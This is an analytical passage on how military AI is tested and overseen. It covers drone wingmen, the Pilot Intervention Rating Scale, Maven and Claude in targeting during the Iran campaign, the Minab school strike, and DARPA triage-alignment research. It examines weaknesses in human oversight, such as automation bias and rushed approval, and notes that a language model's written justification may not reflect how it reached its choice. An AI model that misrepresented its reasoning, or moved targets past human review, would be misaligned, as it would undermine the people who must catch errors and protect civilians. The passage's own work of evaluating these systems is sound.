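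- **Count the operator's attention.** Someone landing a drone with a joystick can manage one, while someone supervising patrols in fixed areas might manage hundreds. A fighter pilot at full speed might have time for one command every five minutes. A task that needs more commands than the operator can give should count as harder.

Classifying tasks by how difficult they are for the software is sensible, since the Navy's helicopter coped with blinding dust but not with sandbags. But the same task may not be equally difficult for every program. In February 2026 the Air Force was flying Collins Aerospace's program on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44A, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Boundary-keeping could be easy for one and hard for the other. The manual could use the same categories for every aircraft,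 but each program, and probably each major update, would need its own ratings.

### Should a surprise stop the test?

The turn that Search describes was unexpected and wrong, and his example of correct but unexpected behaviour is hypothetical. The head-on passes of 2020 are a better example because they were real and won under the rules in force. But people could judge them only because they knew exactly how the contest was scored. In the air, an operator who sees an aircraft turn the wrong way has to guess why.

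The argument for stopping is stronger than Search allows. As Porter and colleagues warned, even a good surprise is a reason to doubt the testers' other predictions. A pause also helped General Atomics in April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company paused flying the same day, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Its review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed by May 21, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The pause lasted about six weeks at most. The autopilot was at fault in this case, but a supervisor who sees an aircraft behave oddly may not know whether the autopilot or the mission software is responsible.

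The two positions fit together better than they first appear, because they apply to different situations. Let p be the chance that a surprise is a fault, B the benefit of letting a good surprise run, and C the cost of letting a fault run. Overriding is the better choice when

p × C > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + C)

On a test flight, a clever manoeuvre gains very little and a fault could destroy an aircraft. If the harm from a fault (C) is 50 times the benefit of a correct manoeuvre (B), the operator should override whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2%, which in practice means nearly always. In combat, hesitation may get a pilot killed. If C is only four times B, the threshold is 20%, and an operator with good reason to trust the software should often let it continue.

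The formula also shows that operators need more than the probabilities in Search. A reliability map estimates p, but operators also need some idea of the consequences, which change from one mission to the next. A wingman that wanders off course is a minor problem over empty sea but could kill a dozen people beside a tanker.

Estimating p takes a lot of data. If testers stop to investigate every surprise and find that the first 20 were all correct, the formula for clean trials gives them 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of surprises are faults. That would meet the combat threshold of 20%, but the 2% threshold would take about 150 correct surprises in a row. A major software update would put much of that count in doubt. Simulators can supply the data more cheaply, as Search suggests, but they have to reproduce whatever causes the faults. Stopping tests to investigate surprises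 would therefore help the Air Force learn when operators can safely let surprising behaviour continue.

The third part of the proposal is hard to reconcile with his main argument. A wingman flying at 400 knots covers about 33 nautical miles in five minutes. If its commander can give it only one command in that time, nobody is judging its unexpected actions on their merits, because most will be over before anyone has looked at them. It is right to rate such tasks as harder, but some of them should have fixed limits like those Costello proposed for the helicopter, with the operator's judgement reserved for slower decisions.

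### Scoring the pilot's interventions

The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale is meant to record events like Search's override. Joslin, a former FAA test pilot who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed it in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) and modelled it on the Cooper-Harper scale for aircraft handling. He argues that AI that replaces a pilot must perform at least as well and as safely as a human, including in situations that nobody foresaw, and that authorities have no agreed way to show that it does.

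The evaluator answers yes/no questions about whether the pilot had to intervene, whether the flight could continue, and whether the aircraft or anybody's life was in danger. The answers determine the condition, which is normal, abnormal or emergency and reflects the consequence that the intervention prevented. The score within that condition depends on whether the pilot used an existing procedure, such as one from a checklist, or had to adapt or invent one. The evaluator also notes which AI system was involved and what the pilot did.

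Someone then reviews whether each intervention was justified, since a pilot who takes over without good reason can make a flight less safe. Without this review, a system would score badly when a nervous safety pilot interrupted correct but unexpected behaviour, and its developers would have an incentive to train that behaviour out.

The scale is easy to use in flight, and Joslin wants it in both developmental and operational tests. But the rating depends on what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody observed. One evaluator could call the event mild because Search's override used a planned heading and the flight was never in immediate danger. Another could call it serious because of the possible collision. Replaying the flight in a simulator without the override would help settle the rating.

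A bigger weakness is that the scale can't by itself show that an AI equals a human, which is its stated purpose. That would require a comparison with human performance, such as how often an instructor has to take over from a qualified pilot flying the same missions. The scale also does little to measure how well the AI accomplishes its mission. An aircraft that circled safely at the edge of every fight would need no interventions and get an excellent rating, even though it left its human partners to fight alone. Military testers could use the scale to judge safety, but they would need a separate measure of effectiveness.

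### Production before published results

The Air Force hasn't waited for such measures. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for the first group of aircraft and contracts for mission software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). General Atomics and Anduril will build the aircraft, and six other companies will compete on the software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The orders came ten months after the YFQ-42A's first flight and eight months after the YFQ-44A's. By September the service wanted at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032, more than in its recent plans (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

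The Army also ordered the Sergeant York before testing it properly, but the Air Force has involved typical users much earlier. Its Experimental Operations Unit works out how to use the aircraft. In April 2026 the unit's airmen ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with operators as well as engineers and test pilots in charge, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. In July the unit took both types to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where it flew them with crewed aircraft, loaded inert missiles and ran simulated combat scenarios.

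The Air Force's operational test centre observed the Creech exercise under what the service calls a new rapid procedure. Its commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said that exercises like this provide data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". This follows the advice to involve operational testers early, and it should expose problems while they are easy to fix. But the unit designed the exercise to develop tactics, so the testers could learn only from what it chose to fly. In an operational test, the testers would choose the threats and conditions in advance and try to include those in which the aircraft might fail.

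Weapons testing has also begun. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that the YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, and stresses that humans kept control over the release. A test against a digital target can show that the aircraft launches the missile properly, but it is weak evidence that the aircraft and missile could destroy an enemy trying to escape.

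Almost no independent findings about these aircraft are public. The table of contents of DOT&E's March 2026 annual report lists no article on them, but the report covers the year to September 2025, and only the YFQ-42A had flown by then. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published two weeks after the production contracts, has no separate entry for them either. Most of what outsiders know comes from the manufacturers, the Air Force's announcements and Search's article.

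None of these accounts gives a target for the mission. A natural target, modelled on the Sergeant York's, would be for a group of fighters with uncrewed wingmen to lose fewer crewed aircraft, or destroy more enemy aircraft, than the same group without them. Testers could then count a surprising manoeuvre as correct if it helped the group, even if no one would have taught it to a pilot.

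## AI that finds targets and the gap between accuracy and mission success

The uncrewed fighters have no published mission results yet, but US forces used the Pentagon's target-finding software, Maven, to help choose targets in the 2026 war in Iran. Officials credit it with a much faster pace of attack, and most of the public evidence is about that pace. There is much less evidence about whether the software picked the right targets, and hardly any about what hitting them achieved.

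### From an image to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted computer vision to go through the footage first. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. Officers now use the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

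Image models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and a person confirms or rejects each label. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the units that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches its effect on the same screen. Since late 2024 the system has also included Anthropic's language model Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

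Testers could take measurements at every step, but the right answer gets harder to establish towards the end.

| Step | What testers could count | Can they know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks objects | Share of real targets marked; share of marks that are right | Yes, if they placed the vehicles |
| A person checks the marks | Wrong marks rejected; right marks kept | Yes, in a staged test |
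| Software ranks the targets | Agreement with experienced staff | Only partly, because staff disagree |
| An officer approves a strike | Time taken; wrong targets approved | Yes, if they plant wrong targets |
| A weapon hits | Share of targets destroyed | Usually, from later images |
| The enemy can do less | Fall in missile launches; friendly losses; civilian deaths | Slowly, and with many other causes involved |

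Early results came mostly from the first few steps. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell widely regarded as the most efficient in US history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003. In the corps's own evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in 2024 and human analysts 84%, according to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site. That is the latest public comparison, and image models have improved since, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap still exists.

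### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose there are 10,000 vehicles in an area and 50 of them are missile launchers. A detector marks 90% of the launchers and wrongly marks 1% of everything else. It therefore marks 45 launchers and about 100 trucks, buses and tractors, so only about 31% of its alerts are right.

Accuracy, a common measure, is the share of vehicles classified correctly. This detector scores 99%, but a program that never marked anything would score 99.5%, because only one vehicle in 200 is a launcher. For nine in ten alerts to be right, with recall still at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,000.

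As with the eye test, the result depends on how common the targets are. If 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector would mark 4,500 of them and only 50 other vehicles, and 99% of its alerts would be right. A detector will therefore look much better on a test range where almost every vehicle is an enemy one than in a city. War on the Rocks reports the 60% and 84% figures but not the mix of objects they were measured on, so we can't tell from them how many of Maven's alerts would be false in a war.

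### What human review changes

A person checks the alerts, so the detector's 100 mistakes needn't all become wrong strikes. The number that do depends on the reviewers' error rates. The table's error rates are invented, and every row uses the same detector.

| Reviewers | Launchers approved, of 50 | Other vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every alert | 45 | 100 | 31% |
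| Careful: keep 95% of the right alerts, reject 90% of the wrong ones | 43 | 10 | 81% |
| Rushed: keep 95%, reject 50% | 43 | 50 | 46% |
| Deferential: keep 99%, reject 10% | 45 | 90 | 33% |

Reviewers who spend five minutes on each alert need about 12 hours of work to get through all 145. At half a minute each, they need a little over an hour. In every row, the reviewers also miss the five launchers that the detector missed, because they look only at what it marked.

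Deference to the machine, which psychologists call automation bias, can also cancel out the accuracy gained from a better detector. Suppose engineers cut the false-alarm rate by 90%, leaving only 10 false alerts. If reviewers then trust the software and approve every alert, 82% of their approvals are right, about the same as when careful reviewers used the worse detector. The unit saves a lot of time but hits just as many wrong vehicles.

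The case for speed is still strong. If launchers move every half hour, missiles aimed from an accurate target list that takes an hour to approve will hit empty ground. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give them far more time to think about each target. Commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets, and the published speed figures don't show how much went to each use.

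### The campaign in Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Senior officials have confirmed that they relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Claude's role is less certain. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a Washington Post account reprinted by The News International, describes Claude as the most advanced AI the military had used in war. But the reports rested on two unnamed sources, and the Pentagon hadn't clarified how it was using the model, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). According to The Decoder's summary of these accounts, the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities, recommended weapons based on stocks and past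 results, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

The speed claims need care because each uses a different baseline. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. War on the Rocks puts the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times. None of these comparisons separates the targets Maven proposed from those planners had already chosen, as they usually do for buildings and other fixed sites.

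A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Project Maven has since reported a rate of 5,000 a day, or one every 17 seconds, and intelligence officials want to reach 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. At that hourly rate, a cell of 20 people could spend 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision. Nobody has published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the actual time per decision could be much longer. Small error rates still matter at this scale, because if 1% of 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 places.

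Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said the AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". US officials also argue that quick repeated strikes stopped Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. Such an effect on the mission would be measurable in principle, from how soon a damaged missile battery fires again or how many missiles Iran launches each day, but the published evidence is thin. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, but these figures only measure what US forces hit. The only specific claim about anything other than volume comes from an unnamed source who, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Even if launches fell, the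 cause might have been the number of bombs, the quality of the target list or Iran's own shortage of missiles.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that an investigation still under way had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps didn't show that the site had long since become civilian, and that the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare nevertheless calls AI's role unclear, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime".

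Most accuracy scores would have missed this failure because the mistake was in the record of what the building was for. A detector that marked the building as a building was correct, and a missile that hit the given coordinates was accurate. Software could have made this worse by moving an old record onto a strike list faster than anyone could question it. It could also have helped if its developers had designed it to compare old records with recent images and flag a playground. A test would therefore have to include sites whose use has changed and score the whole cell on whether it notices.

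The White House maintains that all the targets were legitimate, while news organisations have documented destroyed civilian buildings. Critics blame reliance on AI for some of that harm. Nobody has published a count comparing errors in strikes proposed by software with those in strikes planned by people, so there is no good evidence yet on whether Maven raised or lowered civilian deaths per strike.

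### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon had decided before the war to move faster. The strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that don't come from statute. The board can't waive the law on operational testing of major weapons, but it could waive the AI test manual, which is only department policy and excludes generative AI anyway.

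Hegseth gave the reasons in a speech that month, which NPR quotes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story on KJZZ. He expects a long race in military AI and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Even War on the Rocks, which criticises the policy, calls the removal of old barriers long overdue. A network security approval can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a company may have replaced the model several times. According to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the strategy also directs the department to measure how new AI affects missions, which is the right thing to measure.

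Whether 30 days is too short depends on whether testers already have a file of past cases with known answers. If they do, they could run a new model through 299 cases in a day, and if it got them all right, they could be 95% confident that it errs less than 1% of the time. At 1,000 targets a day, an error rate just under 1% could still mean nearly ten wrong targets daily. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases, which is feasible in a month if the file exists. Building the file takes much longer, and after testing the model on those cases, testers still have to test it with its users. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models and has no independent infrastructure to check them.

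The need for such a file is growing. The Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to drop limits on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is challenging the order in court. In May the department raised the number of AI companies it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. What the campaign showed about target lists made with Claude may not hold for its replacement. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars and ordered standard test methods, but it assigned no office or money to the work.

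### Ten projects and their safeguards

GAO's October report covers individual projects, including AI that identifies targets, processes surveillance and supports tactical decisions. Ten offices in the department each answered the auditors' questions about one project between June and August 2025, before the new strategy. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the counts. Six offices had identified risks in operational use and four had not. Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Seven said they would monitor the system's output continuously after fielding, and three didn't know whether they would.

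The four offices that hadn't identified risks are a bigger worry than those that had, because an office that has identified risks has at least looked for them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the principles are guidance in a memo, not rules. Nine offices had set up oversight bodies or begun to. GAO cautions that ten cases can't represent the 378 AI projects that the department has counted, a figure that is probably too low.

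The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps projects follow the principles, had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing but had told the auditors they were unlikely to hire during a reorganisation. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the paper that people should treat responsible AI and operationally effective AI as the same thing. The two overlap a lot, since crews who know a system's limits use it better, but a project could satisfy every principle and still produce a system that finds no targets.

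### The desert trials

In July 2026 the Army tested the technology in the field at Project Convergence Capstone 6. The exercise ran from July 20 to 29 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, with nearly 10,000 troops from five countries and more than 90 technologies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. A US regiment that specialises in playing the enemy chose how to fight back and jammed radio signals.

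Heat and hills caused much of the trouble. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that one infantryman said Anduril's Bolt-M drone overheated if it hovered too long. He had flown it less than half its advertised range of over 12 miles, partly because units had to share the airspace. Other drones lost their links behind ridges. The soldiers also identified targets themselves from the video feed, and none whom DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were connected to the Army's new command network. A detection that stays on one soldier's goggles can't speed up anyone else's decision. The Wall Street Journal similarly described drones without full autonomy and operators who got no help from AI, according to a summary by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site.

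The Army's account is more favourable. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, said the shared picture of friendly and enemy positions worked and let the force fire and move faster. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, an Arabic summary of the Journal's report, says officials reported that data sharing had cut the time to plan missions and brief troops by two-thirds. A scout platoon down to a single armoured vehicle also hid in a valley and used drones to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing itself. One platoon's story can't establish a rate, but a measure of effectiveness would count this kind of result.

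The exercise had some features of a proper operational test, including ordinary soldiers, an enemy free to choose its tactics and no vendors in the training area. But the operators were not adequately trained. Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, said it had very little time with them beforehand, so it was hard to tell a bad drone from an inexperienced pilot. The Army's evaluators also concentrated on the command network, matching soldiers' complaints with the system's digital logs. To judge the drones fairly, they would need to train the crews properly and run the trials again.

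### Meaningful human certification

Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control" over weapons that choose their own targets. Mary Cummings, who proposed licensing examinations for machines, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that the phrase has no settled meaning. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches until impact and can call it off. In either case the person may be tired and short of time and information. In 1994, two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. People controlled the weapons when they were fired, and one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

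Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" instead, in two layers. First, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and states the conditions under which it remains so. Second, somebody certifies that the weapon can recognise and engage that target with better odds than a human while keeping to the rules of engagement. In Cummings' view, the Tomahawk cruise missile passes for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019, no system based on machine learning passed for moving targets. Cummings thought there would be an obligation to use one if it ever did. Manufacturers would also have to share the burden of proof and lose their legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

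The second layer is a test that the Pentagon could run. If human analysts identify 84% of objects correctly and a new system's true rate is 90%, testers would need about 200 independent identifications for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the system is better. (This treats the human figure as exact, and a system could pass on average and still fail badly on ambulances.)

The first layer is harder, and developments in war and software have raised doubts about it since 2019. Cummings counted fixed targets as cases of low uncertainty, but acknowledged that mistakes happen there too. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty maps and a review that failed to catch the error. The Minab school was also a fixed target. Its position was well known, but the maps were wrong about its use. Cummings assumed that people choose the targets and machines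 only find them. When software proposes and ranks the targets, approval at the first layer may be as quick as the approval at the end, with the same weaknesses.

Advocates of human control at the moment of use reply that certification happens too early. A person can certify a bridge as a target on Monday, but if a bus is crossing it on Tuesday, only someone watching can stop the attack. Nilza Amaral, of the British research institute Chatham House, told The National that human approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply rely on the machine. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that designers, commanders and operators exercise control at different times. Operators may have the least control, because of fatigue, overload and screens that hide uncertainty, but they remain essential, since only they can end an attack that is going wrong.

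Cummings and the defenders of human control disagree less than the slogans suggest, because both doubt that a hurried person at a screen is a reliable safeguard. They differ over whether to keep that person when the machine has the better record. Testers could measure how much this last check catches by giving a working target cell a list with planted errors, such as a barracks that has become a clinic. They would run the list at the speed of the Iran campaign and count the errors that each stage of review removes. Running the same list at half the speed would show how many more errors the cell catches with more time.

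## Triage decisions on which experts disagree

Testers can plant a clinic on a target list because everyone agrees that striking it would be wrong. They can't plant a clear error like this in decisions where qualified people make different choices and can all defend them. Suppose a bomb wounds three soldiers and only one medic reaches them. One soldier has a chest wound and a 40% chance of living if the medic treats him at once, but he will die otherwise. The other two have moderate wounds, and each has a 90% chance of living with prompt treatment and 60% without it. The medic has time to treat either the chest wound or both moderate wounds.

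Treating the moderate wounds saves 1.8 soldiers on average, and treating the chest wound saves 1.6, so many medics would leave the man with the chest wound. Others would treat him because he is the only one certain to die without help. The medics disagree about whether to save the most lives or to help whoever is in the greatest danger, so exact survival odds don't settle the question.

In real cases, the people deciding aren't given the odds. After a gunman fired on a concert crowd in Las Vegas in October 2017, one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. A small team had to sort them over several hours (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025).

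### Copying a trusted person

DARPA, the Pentagon agency that ran the simulated dogfights, has a research program called In the Moment for decisions like these. The usual ways of evaluating AI need people to agree on the right outcome, so the program instead uses a trusted person as the standard (DARPA, 2022). Researchers measure how that person decides, build an algorithm that decides in a similar way, score how closely the two match, and test whether people would hand decisions to the algorithm. The long-term aim is an algorithm that can make such decisions without human supervision.

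DARPA (2023) described two phases, first triage in small units and then mass-casualty events. Different contractors profile the people, build the algorithms and run the evaluation, so the builders don't evaluate their own work. The second phase began in April 2025 and also covers cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a page by Kitware, one of the builders.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, profile people by stable traits, which the program calls decision-maker attributes, such as the weight a medic gives to the number of lives saved or to the quality of life survivors can expect. Participants fill in questionnaires and then work through short scenarios, each of which forces a trade-off on one attribute. Because the same person's choices vary from case to case, the researchers record a spread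 of choices. When they used a single number as the target instead, match scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for algorithms designed to match perfectly.

The researchers compare the person's spread with the algorithm's, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In a simplified version with only two possible choices, it is

D = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

The medic saves the greater number in a share p of cases and the algorithm in a share q, and m is the average of p and q. H measures unpredictability, from 0 for someone who always makes the same choice to 1 for a coin toss. If the medic saves the greater number in 80% of cases and the algorithm does so in 60%, D is about 0.03. If the algorithm does so in 20%, D is about 0.28.

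Two decision-makers can have a divergence of zero and still make different decisions. For example, a medic and an algorithm that each save the greater number half the time would have identical shares but could disagree about every casualty. The researchers' later method reduces this problem by comparing the answers to each scenario with those of a reference group.

Some of the algorithms are language models instructed to weigh an attribute heavily or lightly. Others look up past triage decisions that fit the wanted profile. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced triage questions for testing the language models. The answers reflect six different attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, saving the most people, and moral desert. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief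 more severely. Without a profile, the model treats the thief first. When instructed to give moral desert a high weight, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

### Do medics trust an algorithm that decides as they do?

In an early trial with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between how well an algorithm matched a participant and how much the participant trusted it. They thought they had used too few scenarios, about 12 per attribute, when their analysis suggested 30 to 50. Participants also often found the scenarios unclear.

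In the next study, the researchers gave an estimate of injury severity for each casualty. Participants now put more trust in algorithms that matched them on saving the most lives, but matching on quality of life was still only weakly linked to trust. The researchers then rescored the same data with a new method and found a link for both attributes. This is weak evidence, because researchers who score the same data in several ways will sometimes find a link by chance. Results from a new group of participants, scored only by the new method, would be more convincing.

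Smith and colleagues asked 263 civilians with no medical training to judge a fictional decision-maker's choices. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant. Leaving out the explanation for a choice seemed to lower trust, but the effect could easily have been due to chance. They also suggest that explanations work best on people who already agree, but the differences behind this suggestion were small and could easily have been due to chance too.

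The most relevant results come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, which reports on 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. It covers four attributes: how much weight a person gives to a casualty's blame for the situation, ties to the person's own unit, the person's own safety, and searching for more casualties over staying with those already found. Participants' trust in an algorithm had a correlation of about 0.22 with how closely it matched them on these attributes, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. But when participants had to choose between a matched and an unmatched algorithm, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. These findings are compatible, because a person can rate two algorithms almost equally and still consistently prefer one of them.

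The 85% figure comes from a forced choice between algorithms, so it doesn't show whether medics would rather keep the decision themselves. The matched and unmatched algorithms also differed from each other more than the medics did, so some of the preference may arise because the unmatched algorithm decided unlike any medic. In that case, an algorithm matched to the typical medic might do nearly as well. However, the attribute scores also predicted what participants did in a less scripted virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties, so the profiles seem to capture real differences between participants.

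Britain ran its own trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, at Colchester and Brize Norton. Participants learned only after the exercise that they had been judging an AI. The analysis was still to come in March 2026, when Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, published the announcement *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. All of these studies measured trust or delegation in made-up scenarios, so they could not show whether real patients end up better off, as clinical trials of diagnostic AI can.

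### Good decisions that end badly

Testers could count survivors instead, but a single scene is very poor evidence of which rule saves more lives. Suppose two medics face the bomb scene separately and make opposite choices. If the casualties' fates are independent, the medic who treats the moderate wounds saves more soldiers about 38% of the time, the medic who treats the chest wound saves more about 23% of the time, and otherwise they save the same number. To have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence, testers would need about 180 scenes for each rule. They would still have to decide whether saving the most lives is the right goal.

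People judge decisions by their results even when they have better information. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions such as a physician's choice to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would reduce his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 if he survived it, but 8% of patients die from it, so the average gain was 3.8 years. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people.

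Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. Results over a series of similar decisions show whether the decision-maker's estimates were right. A bad result is also a reasonable ground for suspicion when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Investigators of a battlefield death are often in that position, and a machine can help them more than a person can if its designers make it record the information it had.

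### What the system has to record

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, argue that mission results can't establish whether a system decides dependably. Like Porter and colleagues, they want testers to examine how it reaches its choices. The paper divides a decision into perceiving the situation, reasoning about it and selecting an action. Applied to triage, the division looks like this:

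| Where the error arises | Example | What testers need in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The system reads a weak pulse as no pulse | Sensor readings, and what the system took them to mean |
| Reasoning | It reads the pulse correctly but wrongly predicts that the man can't survive | Its estimate of each casualty's chances at that moment |
| Selection | Its predictions are right, but it treats someone whom its own priorities rank lower | The options it considered, its priorities and its choice |

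Sparrow and colleagues illustrate the need with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her but hadn't taken evasive action. Its software might have mistaken her for a plastic bag, expected her to be out of the way in time, or been designed to leave the response to the safety driver. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the crash alone doesn't show which one is true. Porter and colleagues recommend building a recorder into every such system, so that exercises and real missions also supply data.

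A language model's written justification isn't an adequate log, since it may not match what produced the choice. Medics also don't need to see everything the system records. In an experiment that Sparrow and colleagues describe, people guiding a convoy of robots did best when the planning software showed the reason for each suggested change of route. When it also showed how old its information was, they became complacent and relied on it too much.

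Good logs would let testers find a triage system's mistakes, including those that happened to end well. But in the bomb scene, a system could correctly assess every wound and estimate every casualty's chance of survival, and still have to make the choice the medics disagree about.

### Scoring when there is no best option

People who run military training simulations have a similar problem. An instructor can usually name the correct move for one pilot facing one threat, but Phillips, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Envelopes for Defining Performance Metrics in Complex Scenarios*, say that this stops working as the number of participants grows. In one of their examples, four aircraft attack three missile sites and a ground target, and evaluators have to judge how well the aircraft manage time, fuel and weapons, both separately and as a group. Such a mission can go wrong even if no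 pilot breaks a rule, and instructors with different priorities may grade it differently.

Their solution is a "behavior envelope", which consists of the situation in which it applies, what the evaluators expect there, and a score for how closely the behaviour fits, rather than a simple pass or fail. An envelope for triage might apply whenever casualties outnumber medics. The evaluators could expect the medic to look at everybody within two minutes, stop any bleeding that a tourniquet can stop, and return to check on the people left waiting. Someone who took two and a half minutes would lose a few points, and someone who never looked at the third casualty would lose many. Both choices in the bomb scene could earn full marks.

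This is a better starting point than searching for the one right answer, because experts who disagree about the best choice can often agree about the bad ones. An envelope is useful even when incomplete, so experts can begin with the most dangerous errors. But an envelope, like the Navy helicopter's contract, covers only what its writers thought to include.

### Whose judgement to copy

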